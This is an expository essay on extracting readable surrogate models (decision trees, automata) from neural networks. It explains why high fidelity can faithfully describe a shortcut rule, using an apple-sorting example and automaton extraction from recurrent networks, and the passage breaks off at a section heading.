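# Faithful explanations of a wrong rule: surrogate models that agree with a model that has learned a shortcut

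## Surrogate models, agreement scores and shortcuts

A surrogate model is a simple, readable model, such as a short decision tree or a list of if-then rules, built to imitate a complex one. Neural networks and large ensembles of trees often predict well but have far too many parameters for a person to read, whereas a person can check a surrogate line by line. Researchers usually grade a surrogate by how often its outputs agree with the complex model's. A high agreement score is evidence about what the complex model does, but it doesn't show whether that is what the designers wanted.

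A fruit-packing plant trains a neural network to flag bruised apples. For each apple, the network receives a dozen readings, such as firmness, colour and weight, plus the number of the conveyor lane (1 or 2), which the logging software happened to record. During the season that supplied the training data, workers moved any apple that looked doubtful onto lane 2. The trained network does well on new apples from that season. To learn how it works, an analyst runs it on 1,000 of these apples and fits a decision tree to its outputs. The tree tests only the lane, labelling apples on lane 2 "bruised" and the rest "sound", and it agrees with the network on 990 of the 1,000 apples. The analyst has correctly found that the network goes by the lane, though nobody at the plant wanted apples judged that way.

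The case involves three mappings. The intended rule, h, is the one the designers wanted the model to learn: an apple counts as bruised if an inspector who cut it open would find damaged flesh. The learned policy, f, is the mapping from inputs to outputs (or to actions, if the model controls an agent) that the trained model follows. The surrogate, g, is the analyst's tree.

Extraction is any procedure that produces a surrogate from a trained model. The usual recipe is short. Collect some inputs, run the model on each one, label the input with the model's answer rather than the true one, and fit a tree, a rule list or an equation to the resulting pairs. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, a survey, put the general problem as a choice of g from some readable class of models so as to minimise

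L(g, f) + λR(g)

where L measures disagreement with the model, R measures how complicated the surrogate is, and λ sets how much disagreement the analyst will accept for a simpler description. The intended rule h does not occur in the expression at all.

Most surrogates only have to match the model on a finite set of inputs. Vidal and Ferry describe a stricter method, "born-again trees", which turns a random forest into the smallest single decision tree with the same output on every possible input. Finding that tree is NP-hard (no known method solves all large instances quickly). An exact copy describes the forest without error but keeps its rule, so if the forest sorts apples by lane, the copy does too.

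### Fidelity and task accuracy

Fidelity compares the surrogate with the learned policy, and task accuracy compares it with the intended rule. For models that output a category, both are shares of a set X of test inputs. In the form that Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, gave them, with the letters changed to match:

fidelity of g = 1 − Prob[g(x) ≠ f(x)]

task accuracy of g = 1 − Prob[g(x) ≠ h(x)]

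The task accuracy of the model itself has f in place of g in the second line.

Suppose that half of the 1,000 apples are bruised, with 480 of the bruised ones on lane 2 and 480 of the sound ones on lane 1. For the other 40, judging by lane gives a different answer from judging by the flesh. Inputs like these, for which a misleading cue and the intended rule give different answers, are called conflict inputs. The next season, the plant installs a machine that assigns lanes at random, but the network still follows the lane.

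| | Old season | Random lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict inputs | 40 of 1,000 | about 500 of 1,000 |
| Fidelity of the tree | 99% | 99% |
| Task accuracy of the tree | 96% | about 50% |
| Task accuracy of the network | 95–97% | about 49–51% |

The accuracies of the tree and the network fall together because the two disagree on only ten apples in a thousand. Fidelity does not change, so the plant could not have used it to detect the problem.

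When a model outputs a number, such as a price, a surrogate will rarely match it exactly, so fidelity is the share of the model's variance that the surrogate reproduces: 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x)), known as R². *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) reports a fidelity of 0.92 for a linear surrogate fitted to the outputs of a network that predicts medical insurance costs. Against the true costs, the network had an R² of 0.87 and the surrogate only 0.67, below the 0.78 of a linear regression trained directly on the data. The network beat that regression and shows no sign of having learned a wrong rule. The surrogate captured most of what the network did but lost the part that made the network more accurate than the regression. A reader who sees only the 0.92 cannot tell whether the surrogate has reproduced a wrong rule or lost part of a good one.

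### Why training settles on a shortcut

A shortcut is a learned policy that relies on a cue which matches the intended rule in the training data but not in general. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) did much to popularise the term. It defines shortcuts as policies that do well on new data from the same source as the training data but fail on data that differ systematically from it.

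Geirhos and colleagues give the toy example of a network that has to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: go by shape, count the white pixels (moons are smaller), or go by position. A standard fully connected network learned position, and it did no better than random guessing when the researchers moved the objects around. People expect the network to learn shape, as its designers intended, but nothing in the training pictures favours shape over position.

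Networks often learn an available shortcut instead of the intended rule even when both would fit, partly because some cues are easier to extract. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) summarises a finding by Hermann and colleagues that which feature a network uses depends jointly on how reliably the feature indicates the label and how easily the network can extract it from the input. The lane number is right 96 times in 100 and is a single reading, whereas a bruise might show only in some combination of firmness, colour and weight. Geirhos and colleagues point out that the standard loss function for classification does little to drive further learning once a network has found a simple predictor, and that gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights by which networks learn, tends towards simple functions anyway. Architecture also matters, since a convolutional network, which applies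 the same filters everywhere in a picture, could not have learned the position shortcut.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove that a two-layer network can learn a shortcut instead of the correct rule in one small setting. Each input is a string of d entries, each +1 or −1. The correct label is +1 if the first two entries differ and −1 if they are the same, so neither entry alone predicts the label. The third entry equals the label in most examples, and the rest are noise. Early in training, the weights on the third entry grow exponentially fast. The network then classifies most examples correctly by a wide margin, so these examples have little further effect on the weights, and the signal from the first two entries stays suppressed. As d grows, accuracy tends to 1 on examples where the third entry matches the label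 and to 0 on those where it does not, even with about as much data as would suffice to learn the correct rule if the third entry were uninformative. A surrogate that always answers with the third entry would therefore agree with this network almost everywhere, including on inputs where the third entry conflicts with the label.

The theorem assumes an extreme correlation, in which the share of conflict inputs shrinks towards zero as d grows. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that when this share stays constant, the network eventually learns the correct rule but doesn't forget the shortcut.

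*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) examines how much data it takes to dislodge a shortcut. It treats learning as compression, in which the learner minimises the combined length of its rule and a list of the rule's exceptions. With 100 training apples, the lane rule leaves about four exceptions, which add little length. With 100,000, it leaves about 4,000, and at some point a longer rule about firmness and colour makes the total shorter. On a semi-synthetic benchmark, networks moved from feature to feature along the same path as an ideal compressor. I think this is compatible with the warning of Geirhos and colleagues that larger datasets do not make shortcuts disappear, because more data helps only if it contains conflict inputs. If the workers had never put a sound apple on lane 2 or a bruised one on lane 1, the lane rule would have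 been as good as any other even after ten million apples.

### Tree extraction and the fidelity-accuracy dilemma

The practice is older than deep learning. Zhou traces it to the end of the 1980s, when Gallant presented a routine for extracting propositional rules from a simple network. Many early methods depended on the network's internal structure. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) presented TREPAN, an algorithm that only needs to run the network on chosen inputs.

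TREPAN grows a decision tree using the network as an oracle that can label any input. Ordinary tree learning runs short of examples towards the bottom of the tree, because each split divides the data again. TREPAN generates new inputs that satisfy the conditions on the path so far, labels them with the network, and considers at least 1,000 cases before choosing a split. It next expands the node with the most potential to improve fidelity, measured as the share of inputs that reach the node times the rate at which the tree and the network disagree there. Because TREPAN draws each feature's value separately, the generated inputs can also separate cues that occur together in the real data. At the apple plant, some queries would be firm, sound apples on lane 2, and the network's labels for them would reveal that it relies on the lane.

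On four real datasets, the extracted trees agreed with their networks on between 85.7% and 95.9% of test examples. On the heart disease dataset, agreement was 94.1%. The network was 84.5% accurate, the extracted tree 81.8%, and a tree that the standard C4.5 algorithm learned directly from the data 71.0%. The networks were more accurate than the directly learned trees on all four problems, so imitating a network could also produce a more accurate tree, and fidelity and accuracy seemed to be the same goal. But Craven and Shavlik measured accuracy on held-out examples from the same datasets, so predictions based on a cue that was misleading throughout a dataset would have counted as correct.

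In the same year Andrews and colleagues proposed four criteria for extracted rules: fidelity, accuracy, consistency between training runs, and comprehensibility. The field adopted them, but in 2004 Zhou pointed out that the first two conflict, which he called the fidelity-accuracy dilemma. Suppose the network gets a case t wrong, so that f(t) ≠ h(t). The surrogate loses accuracy if it gives the network's answer on t, and loses fidelity if it gives the right one. At 100% fidelity the surrogate is exactly as accurate as the network, so reaching it lowers accuracy whenever the extracted rules had generalised better than the network, as several researchers had found theirs did.

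He resolved this by asking what the surrogate is for. Someone who wants an accurate, readable model to use in place of the network should judge the surrogate by accuracy and ignore fidelity, while someone who wants to understand the network should judge it by fidelity and ignore accuracy. For the second person, a surrogate more accurate than the network is a bad sign, because it cannot be describing how the network works. A shortcut makes the choice stark, because once the lanes are random, a tree corrected to follow the inspector would agree with the network on only about half of the apples.

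*Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* (Bewley, 2020) argues that the dilemma is worse for agents, models that act in an environment over many steps. No list of correct actions exists for an agent, so the closest measure to task accuracy is the reward it collects, and very different policies can collect the same reward. Fidelity can also be measured in several ways, as agreement in the situations that the original agent encounters, in those that the surrogate encounters when it chooses the actions, or in a hand-picked set of interesting ones. These scores differ because a single different action leads to a different next situation, after which the agent and the surrogate encounter increasingly different situations. In one of Bewley's examples, decision trees imitated car-driving policies. The largest trees matched the policies on more than 99.9% of unseen test cases,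 but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. Bewley advises anyone trying to understand the original agent to use the surrogate to find the agent's flaws, and not to put the surrogate in control at all.

By that standard the apple tree is a success. It could be called faithfully wrong, though that is not an established term, because it correctly describes a learned policy that is a shortcut. The fault is in the network, and the remedy is to retrain it on better data. An extraction fails when the surrogate does not describe the learned policy, whatever its fidelity score. If the analyst's tree had split on firmness instead, it might still have agreed with the network on most of the old season's apples, because softness and lane 2 were correlated. The plant would then have been reassured about a network that ignored firmness altogether. *A Unified Approach to Extract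 Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (Bonasera and Carrizosa, 2024) distinguishes external fidelity, which is agreement of outputs and is what the usual score measures, from internal fidelity, which is agreement in how the two models reach those outputs.

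## Why a high agreement score cannot show that the rule is right

Randomizing the lanes at the apple plant ruined the tree's task accuracy without changing its fidelity. Fidelity limits how far a surrogate's task accuracy can differ from the model's, so we can use it to bound the surrogate's accuracy only if we already know the model's. The limits follow from comparing the intended rule h, the learned policy f and the surrogate g.

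### Bounds on the surrogate's error

Write err(f) for the share of inputs on which the model departs from the intended rule, err(g) for the same share for the surrogate, and dis for the share on which surrogate and model disagree, which is 1 minus the fidelity. Wherever the surrogate is wrong, either the model is wrong too or the two disagree, so err(g) is at most err(f) + dis. Swapping surrogate and model gives err(f) ≤ err(g) + dis. And wherever the two disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so dis ≤ err(f) + err(g). Together:

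|err(f) − dis| ≤ err(g) ≤ err(f) + dis

In Craven and Shavlik's heart disease experiment, the network was wrong on 15.5% of test examples and the extracted tree disagreed with it on 5.9%. The tree's error therefore had to lie between 9.6% and 21.4%, and it was 18.2%. The smaller the disagreement, the closer the tree's error must be to the network's. *NN2Rules* (2022) presents a method that leaves no disagreement, because it breaks a network down completely into a list of rules.

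A fidelity score gives only the rate at which the surrogate and the model disagree. If a surrogate has 99% fidelity, its task error is at most 2% when the model's error is 1%, but at least 49% when the model's error is 50%.

Knowing err(f) and dis is not enough to tell whether the surrogate's disagreements with the model correct mistakes or add them. With two possible answers, the surrogate is wrong exactly when the model is wrong or the two disagree, but not both. Hence err(g) = err(f) + dis − 2b, where b is the share of inputs on which the model is wrong and the surrogate corrects it. The surrogate's error is err(f) − dis, the bottom of the interval, if every disagreement corrects a mistake, and err(f) + dis, the top, if every disagreement adds one.

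For numerical outputs, the same inequality holds with root-mean-square errors in place of shares. Eshbaugh's experiment on Californian house prices shows that the fidelity score is a poor guide to accuracy on the task. He trained a network on homes from the middle 80% of the income distribution, fitted a linear surrogate to its outputs, and tested both on the middle group and on the top 10%. Fidelity was about 0.65 in both groups. In the middle group, the surrogate's error was about 0.72 and the network's was 0.52, a difference of 0.199. In the top group, the surrogate's error rose to 0.84, but the network's rose more, to 0.93, which left the surrogate's error 0.086 lower.

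### A worked example with 10,000 apples

Suppose that in a more orderly season the lane and the inspector agree on 9,800 of 10,000 apples, and the network always follows the lane. An analyst has two candidate trees. One uses the lane rule, and the other tests firmness and colour and matches the inspector on every apple.

| Tree | Fidelity, all 10,000 apples | Fidelity, 200 conflict apples | Task accuracy |
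|---|---|---|---|
| Lane | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Firmness and colour | 98% | 0% | 100% |
| Lane, with 3% random errors | about 97% | about 97% | about 95% |

The lane tree, which correctly describes the network, has the higher fidelity, but only by two points. Real extractions are rarely perfect, and if a few superfluous branches make the lane tree err at random on 3% of apples, its fidelity falls to about 97%, below that of the other tree. An analyst who chooses by fidelity will then report that the network examines the fruit. Task accuracy is also higher for the other tree, so looking at both scores doesn't help. On the 200 conflict apples, however, the damaged lane tree still agrees with the network on about 194, while the other tree agrees on none.

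Let d be the share of inputs on which the shortcut and the intended rule disagree, and let ε be the rate of random errors in a surrogate that describes the shortcut. That surrogate has fidelity 1 − ε, while one that describes the intended rule has fidelity 1 − d. The wrong description therefore has higher fidelity whenever ε is larger than d. Craven and Shavlik's trees disagreed with their networks on 4.1% to 14.3% of test examples, and errors of that size could easily hide a shortcut that conflicts with the intended rule on 2% of inputs.

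### How often ordinary tests meet a conflict input

Testing on more data may not help, because conflict inputs may be so rare that even a large random sample contains none. If they make up a share d of the data, n independent draws miss them all with probability (1 − d)^n, which is about 0.37 for d = 0.001 and n = 1,000. At the same d, the plant would need about 3,000 apples for a 95% chance of including at least one conflict apple, and a single disagreement among 3,000 would look like noise. Collecting 100 conflict apples would take a sample of about 100,000.

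Formal guarantees based on random samples have the same weakness. *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) extracts small state machines from networks that classify sequences of numbers, such as share prices. The procedure learns a machine from inputs that the network has labelled, then tests whether the two agree on fresh samples. It also checks whether small changes to an input would flip the machine's output. If such a change also flips the network's output, the procedure reports an instability in the network. Otherwise, it refines the machine. A machine that passes has a statistical guarantee of fidelity and local stability, but only under the distribution that the samples come from.

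If the surrogate and the model agree on all of 300 random inputs, one can be 95% confident that their true rate of disagreement is below 1%. With d = 0.001, replacing the shortcut with the intended rule changes the output on only 0.1% of inputs, a tenth of that bound.

When the two cues always agree, d is zero, and somebody has to change the inputs on purpose to see which cue the network uses. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes contrastive evaluations, which alter an input in one respect and check whether the output changes when it shouldn't. At the plant, this means giving the network the same apple's readings twice, once with lane 1 and once with lane 2. A network that goes by the lane will change its answer every time. The test requires knowing that the lane is irrelevant, but no inspector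 has to cut open any fruit. The paper also discusses comparing performance across subgroups of the test data, but that would fail here because the subgroup of conflict apples is empty.

### Underspecification

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on data from the training source but behave differently elsewhere. Their simplest example is the standard epidemic model of susceptible, infected and recovered people, in which each infected person passes on the disease at a rate β and stays infectious for an average time T. Early on, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/T, so early case counts determine only this difference. A daily growth rate of 0.2 fits both β = 0.3 with T = 10 days and β = 0.4 with T = 5 days. Pairs of β and T that fit the early data equally well can produce forecasts that differ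 by orders of magnitude at the peak.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same ambiguity in real genetic data. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so a formula that predicts a trait can use any one variant in a cluster to stand for the rest. They built 1,000 linear predictors of eye pressure from UK Biobank data, each with different variants representing the clusters. All did about equally well on British test subjects, but their performance varied far more on subjects whom the study classed as "non-British". The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.135, so scores on British subjects were almost no help in choosing a predictor that would work well on the others. A linear formula is already readable and can serve as its own surrogate with 100% fidelity, but reading it would not reveal whether the chosen variants affect eye pressure or merely accompany those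 that do.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases in which a misleading cue improves accuracy on the training source. The plant might be such a case. The workers looked at each apple before moving it, so the lane number may carry information that the sensors miss. If it does, the most accurate predictor for that season would use it, and retraining on the same data should reproduce the fault. But if the procedure is underspecified, two runs that differ only in random seed can learn different shortcuts, and a surrogate extracted from one network may describe the other poorly.

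*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) measures underspecification using the largest set of models that all have low error on the training and validation data but give different answers from one another on almost every input from a wider distribution. The degree of underspecification is the volume of this set divided by the volume of all models that the chosen architecture can express. Performance on familiar data therefore cannot identify the model that will do best on unfamiliar data without further assumptions or more varied data.

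Their method for detecting the problem trains several copies of a network at once. One penalty discourages the copies from responding to the same changes in the input, and another discourages them from responding to changes that natural data would not contain. When trained to answer questions about pictures, three copies gave the same answers on most of the training and validation data but relied on different parts of the pictures. At the plant, one copy might rely on the lane and another on firmness. This would expose the ambiguity even if no one had suspected the lane, though someone would still have to decide which copy to keep.

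Extraction adds a second layer of underspecification, because fitting a surrogate is also a learning problem, with the network's answers as the labels. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats explanations in general as surrogates fitted to a system, and separates several ways in which they fail. Two of these matter here:

- Non-identifiability means that incompatible explanations fit equally well, as a lane tree and a firmness tree would if the two cues never parted.
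- A claim mismatch means that the measured quantity is not the one the claim is about, as when someone cites fidelity as evidence that the network's rule is right.

Other measures of agreement do not solve this problem. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which examines the use of open language models as stand-ins for closed ones, finds that two models can make the same predictions but differ in which parts of the input influence them. Several explanations can also fit when researchers look inside a network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three units each, to compute XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true). It found many different sub-networks that computed XOR perfectly, and several valid interpretations of each one. All of these explanations predict the same outputs, so the ambiguity is about how the network computes its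 answers, not whether the answers are correct.

### Four possible cases

Whether a surrogate describes the network is a separate question from whether the network follows the intended rule. The table shows the four combinations for the apple plant and the results an analyst would see on conflict apples in each case.

| | Network follows the intended rule | Network follows the lane |
|---|---|---|
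| **Tree describes the network** | The tree states the intended rule. Fidelity is high and the network is right. | Faithfully wrong: the tree states the lane rule. Fidelity is high and the network is wrong. |
| **Tree does not describe the network** | Failed extraction. If the tree states the lane rule, it raises a false alarm. Fidelity is low and the network is right. | Failed extraction. If the tree states the intended rule, it gives false reassurance. Fidelity is low and the network is wrong. |

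On ordinary apples, all four can show fidelity and task accuracy of 98% or more. Reading the tree isn't enough to tell them apart either, since a tree that contains the lane rule could describe a bad network correctly or a good one incorrectly. The plant should retrain the network in the first case and repeat the extraction in the second. To find out which case it is, the analyst has to run both the tree and the network on conflict apples, then compare the tree's answers with the network's and the network's with the inspector's.

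This procedure requires some idea of what the shortcut might be, because otherwise we can't tell which inputs are conflict inputs. A failed extraction can also identify a third cue, such as weight, that is neither the lane nor the intended rule. Fidelity on the 200 apples chosen to separate lane from flesh could then fall anywhere between the extremes.

### Does a size limit favour shortcuts?

The formula L(g, f) + λR(g) in the previous section suggests that the complexity penalty weight, λ, can favour shortcuts. The argument that follows is based on arithmetic, not experiments.

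Suppose the network is a good one that classifies apples by their flesh, and that a tree needs 40 splits to reproduce its policy exactly. The lane still matches the inspector on 98% of apples. If R counts splits, the exact tree has a total penalty of 40λ, and a tree with a single split on the lane has a penalty of 0.02 + λ. The lane tree's penalty is lower once λ exceeds about 0.0005. An analyst who would accept an extra 0.1% of disagreement to save one split (λ = 0.001) would then prefer the lane tree, assuming that no tree of intermediate size does better, even though the network never uses the lane. If the network did follow the lane, the lane tree would also have the lowest penalty, at any λ. The analyst would get the lane tree in both cases, so the tree by itself is weak evidence that the network has learned the shortcut.

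Adding conflict apples to the extraction data largely fixes this. If they made up half of the data, the lane tree would disagree with the good network half the time and have a loss of 0.5 + λ. The extra apples can be artificial, like TREPAN's queries. Researchers can also run the same extraction on a control model, a network known to follow the intended rule, to see whether it ever produces the 40-split rule.

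A size limit can also hide a shortcut if the network uses it only in a small part of the data. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) warns that a single surrogate for the whole domain may smooth away regions where the model behaves differently. For example, a network might judge apples by their flesh but pass every apple from one small orchard, which supplies one apple in 2,000. A branch for that orchard would raise the tree's fidelity by at most 0.0005, less than the penalty for a split at λ = 0.001, so the analyst's tree would omit it. *Context-Adaptive Inference* recommends also fitting local surrogates and reporting where they disagree with the global one.

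Irregular errors have a similar effect. Suppose the network follows the intended rule but makes scattered mistakes on 5% of apples. A tree would need many extra branches to reproduce these mistakes. A small tree leaves them out and follows only the intended rule, so its fidelity is 95% and its task accuracy is 100%. This is one way a surrogate can be more accurate than its network, which Zhou warned about.

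A size limit can exaggerate a network's faults or hide them, depending largely on how simple the faults are compared with the intended rule. A lane shortcut takes one split, so it fits within almost any limit. Scattered mistakes are the first to be left out, and an extraction method that has to reproduce them produces a larger model. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017), a specific input to the network justifies each state of the extracted machine, so any complexity in the result comes from the network itself. The extraction fails on some networks trained on formal languages because of their irregular errors.

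### The cost of checking a surrogate on every input

Sampling can miss inputs where an extracted rule fails, so one might prefer to prove that the rule holds for every possible input. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) analyzes how hard this is for rules of the form "if the input satisfies φ, the output satisfies ψ". For networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, checking whether such a rule holds for all inputs is co-NP-complete. A single counterexample refutes the rule and is easy to confirm by running the network on it, but no known method can efficiently rule out counterexamples in every case.

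Wurm's proof shows that even a simple rule can be hard to check. It converts a logical formula into a network whose output reaches 1 only if some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. The rule to check is "if every input lies between 0 and 1, the output is below 1". It holds exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula, and deciding that is a standard hard problem. This is a worst-case result, so particular networks may be much easier to check.

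Wurm also asks whether a set of rules is consistent, meaning that some network could satisfy all of them, and whether it is exhaustive, meaning that it permits at most one output for every input. Both questions are co-NP-hard for the usual if-then rules. A further theorem shows that if a finite set of such rules is consistent and exhaustive for a ReLU network, that network must compute a constant. A network that isn't constant has a sloping stretch somewhere. Shifting the inputs slightly within a small box on that stretch gives a different network, but every output it produces in the box is one the original also produced there, so it satisfies the same rules. The argument relies on outputs that vary continuously. A finite list of rules can still fully describe a network that only sorts inputs into categories, as the complete lists of *NN2Rules* do.

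Related problems are no easier. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues, 2021) proves that deciding whether two networks are equivalent within a given tolerance is coNP-complete. Equivalence can be even harder to decide for networks that process sequences. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) shows that no algorithm can decide in general whether a recurrent language model with ReLU units is equivalent to a given probabilistic automaton, a state machine that assigns probabilities to strings.

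Extraction methods for recurrent networks therefore need another stopping criterion. The 2017 method compares its proposed machine with a second approximation of the network and stops when the two agree. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) points out that this agreement cannot guarantee that either is equivalent to the network.

All of these problems involve comparing a surrogate with a network, or one network with another. Even if the plant proved that its network calls every apple on lane 2 bruised, it would still need the inspector to find out how many of those apples are bruised.

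## Networks trained on formal languages, where the right rule is known exactly

The apple plant needs an inspector because nobody can define a bruised apple in terms of sensor readings. Formal languages avoid this problem. A formal language is a set of strings over a fixed alphabet, such as all strings of 0s and 1s that contain an odd number of 1s. A network trained on it should accept the strings in the set and reject all others. The definition gives the right answer for every possible string, including the rare ones that a random sample would miss.

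Many of these languages are regular, which means a deterministic finite automaton (DFA) can recognise them. A DFA has a finite set of states, including a start state and some accepting states, and a table that gives exactly one next state for each state and letter. It reads a string from left to right and accepts it if the last letter leads to an accepting state. The language of strings with an odd number of 1s, usually called Parity, needs two states, "even" and "odd". A 1 switches between them, a 0 changes nothing, and only "odd" is accepting.

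If the surrogate is also a DFA, researchers can check whether it matches the intended rule on every possible string. Two DFAs have finitely many pairs of states, so stepping through both in parallel shows whether they accept the same strings, even if there are infinitely many. A network has no such finite list of states, so comparisons involving it still depend on running it on particular strings. Because the right answer for each string is known, researchers can score all three pairs (network against language, surrogate against network, surrogate against language) and place the result directly in the table of four cases.

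### Learning an automaton by querying the network

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, by Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, presents a method for recurrent networks, which read a string one letter at a time and update a vector of numbers, the network's state, after each letter. The method uses L*, Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm for learning an unknown regular language from a "teacher" that answers two kinds of question. A membership query asks whether a given string is in the language. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if it isn't, requests a counterexample, a string that the automaton gets wrong. Weiss and colleagues use the trained network as the teacher and make no use of the target language, so L* learns the network's language even if it differs from the target.

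L* records the network's answers in a table. The rows are strings that lead to different states, and the columns are endings that distinguish one state from another. For a network trained on Parity, L* first queries the empty string (rejected), 0 (rejected) and 1 (accepted). Because 1 and the empty string got different answers, they must lead to different states, so L* also queries 10 (accepted) and 11 (rejected). As far as the table shows, 10 leads to the same state as 1, and 11 leads back to the start. Every transition now has a destination, and L* builds the two-state automaton described above. Five answers about strings of at most two letters are enough to produce the exact rule for Parity. The equivalence query still has to determine whether the network follows that rule on a string of a hundred letters.

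A network can answer membership queries by simply running on the string. It cannot answer equivalence queries, so Weiss and colleagues approximate them by dividing the space of network states into regions and treating each region as one state of a second, cruder automaton:

1. Begin with all network states in a single region.
2. Feed the network strings, shortest first, and follow the same strings through the proposed automaton, recording which automaton state goes with which region. Do not continue from a region already visited.
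3. If the network and the automaton give different answers on a string, return that string to L* as a counterexample.
4. If one region has come to go with two different automaton states, find an ending on which those two states lead to different answers. Attach it to the strings that reached the region and run the network on the results. If the network contradicts the automaton on any of them, return that string as a counterexample. Otherwise the region contains states that the network itself treats differently, so split it and start the walk again.
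5. Stop when no conflict remains or the time limit expires, and return the latest automaton.

The first split adds many regions so that the procedure does not stop at a tiny, wrong automaton, and each later split adds just one. The researchers also supply one accepted and one rejected string at the start for the same reason.

Step 4 always checks the network's answer before rejecting the automaton, so every counterexample is a string on which the two differ. It proves that the automaton misdescribes the network. Comparing the string with the definition of the language shows whether the network misclassifies it. If the proposed automaton is exactly the target, this comparison is unnecessary, because any counterexample must be an error of the network.

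### Languages that the method recovered

Weiss and colleagues trained all their networks to 100% accuracy on the training set and kept only those that reached at least 99.9% on further random strings. They began with the seven Tomita grammars, small languages over 0 and 1 that had long served as benchmarks. One consists of all strings without three 0s in a row, and another of all strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. The largest need an automaton with five states. Six of the seven networks scored 100% on the further strings, and the other scored 99.94%. The method returned the target automaton for all seven, in under two seconds each.

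The procedure extracted exactly the target language within 30 seconds for 36 of 54 randomly generated languages, whose targets had five or ten states. Most of the other automata still agreed with their networks on more than 99% of strings. But in one case the procedure stopped before the time limit with a two-state automaton for a five-state target. The three extractions in that group agreed with their networks on an average of 91.06% of training strings, so if the other two were perfect, the two-state automaton agreed on about 73%. Its network had passed the same accuracy filter as the rest, so the error came from the extraction, and agreement between the automaton and the regions had not prevented it.

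An older method, published by Omlin and Giles in 1996, divides each dimension of the state space into equal intervals in advance. On some of the same networks, it often produced over 60,000 states without finishing. The unfinished automata could classify almost no strings of length 1,000, but they often agreed with the network on more than 99% of those they could classify, so a fidelity score that left out the unclassified strings would have looked excellent.

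### The balanced-parentheses networks

Each new level of nesting requires more states, so a DFA can recognise balanced parentheses only up to a limited depth. Weiss and colleagues trained two common kinds of recurrent network, a GRU and an LSTM, on roughly 44,600 strings each, made of letters and parentheses nested up to 11 deep. L* produced a series of automata, each correct up to a certain depth, and the counterexamples increased that depth.

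The researchers ran each extraction twice with a 400-second limit, once using the regions as the source of counterexamples and once using random strings. With regions, the automaton extracted from the GRU reached depth 8 and agreed with the network on 99.98% of the training set. With random strings, it reached depth 2 and agreed on 87.12%. The LSTM's automaton reached depth 8 and 99.98% agreement with regions, and depth 3 and 94.19% agreement with random strings. Random strings are seldom balanced, let alone deeply nested, so random sampling rarely finds one on which a shallow automaton and the network disagree.

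The next-to-last counterexample from the GRU was a string with unbalanced parentheses that the network accepted. The next automaton L* proposed resembled one for balanced parentheses but was not correct to any nesting depth. Weiss and colleagues conclude that the network had overfitted to random peculiarities of its training data.

The 99.98% figure provides very little evidence about this fault. The GRU made no mistakes on its training set, so fidelity and task accuracy are equal on those strings, and the set contains no conflict inputs. An automaton without the fault could have scored just as well. The evidence that the GRU is wrong comes from running the single string through it.

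In a third extraction, the researchers grouped the GRU's states with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and read automata off the clusters. These automata roughly followed balanced parentheses to depth 3 but also accepted some unbalanced strings. Those errors may come from the clustering rather than the GRU, because the clusters are fixed before extraction begins and cannot be corrected against the network.

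### The email network

The email case separates the failure of an extraction from the failure of a network more sharply than any other in the paper. The LSTM had to recognise simple email addresses over an alphabet of 38 characters. It scored 100% on 40,000 training strings, half of them valid addresses, and 100% on 2,000 test strings. Weiss and colleagues then started the extraction, which soon produced counterexamples such as these:

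| String | Network's answer | Valid address? |
|---|---|---|
| 25.net | accepts | no |
| 2hs.net | accepts | no |
| 5x.nem | accepts | no |
| 9s.not | rejects | no |
| 0ch.nom | rejects | no |
| @cp.net | rejects | no |

In the first three rows, the network wrongly accepted strings without an @. In the last three, the network was right and the automaton that L* had proposed was wrong.

After 178 seconds, L* proposed an automaton with 134 states. It received another counterexample 4.43 seconds later and was still processing it when the 400 seconds ran out. The 134-state automaton's accuracy on the training set was close to random. The network classified that set perfectly, so the automaton's fidelity there was about one half, too low for anyone to learn the network's rule from it. An automaton that rejects every string, like the one the k-means extraction returned, would have roughly the same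 fidelity.

The three accepted strings are still sound evidence, because each one was run through the network and the definition of an address determines the correct answer. The automaton only suggested strings to try, which even a poor automaton can do. It also did better than the random sampler, which in the same 400 seconds found nothing beyond the example the researchers had supplied.

It isn't clear from these strings which rule the network follows instead. The first two suggest that it ignores a missing @ as long as the ending is right, but it also accepts 5x.nem, which has neither an @ nor a valid ending, and rejects 9s.not and 0ch.nom. Weiss and colleagues suspect that the behaviour is too complicated for any small DFA. They may be right, but L* also handles noise poorly, and a run that stops at a time limit doesn't show whether the network has no short description or has one with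 a few irregular exceptions. Either way, the network's learned behaviour matches the intended rule on 42,000 strings and departs from it elsewhere. This hardly counts as a faithful explanation of a wrong rule, because the extraction produced no faithful surrogate.

### An extraction that reached the right rule too soon

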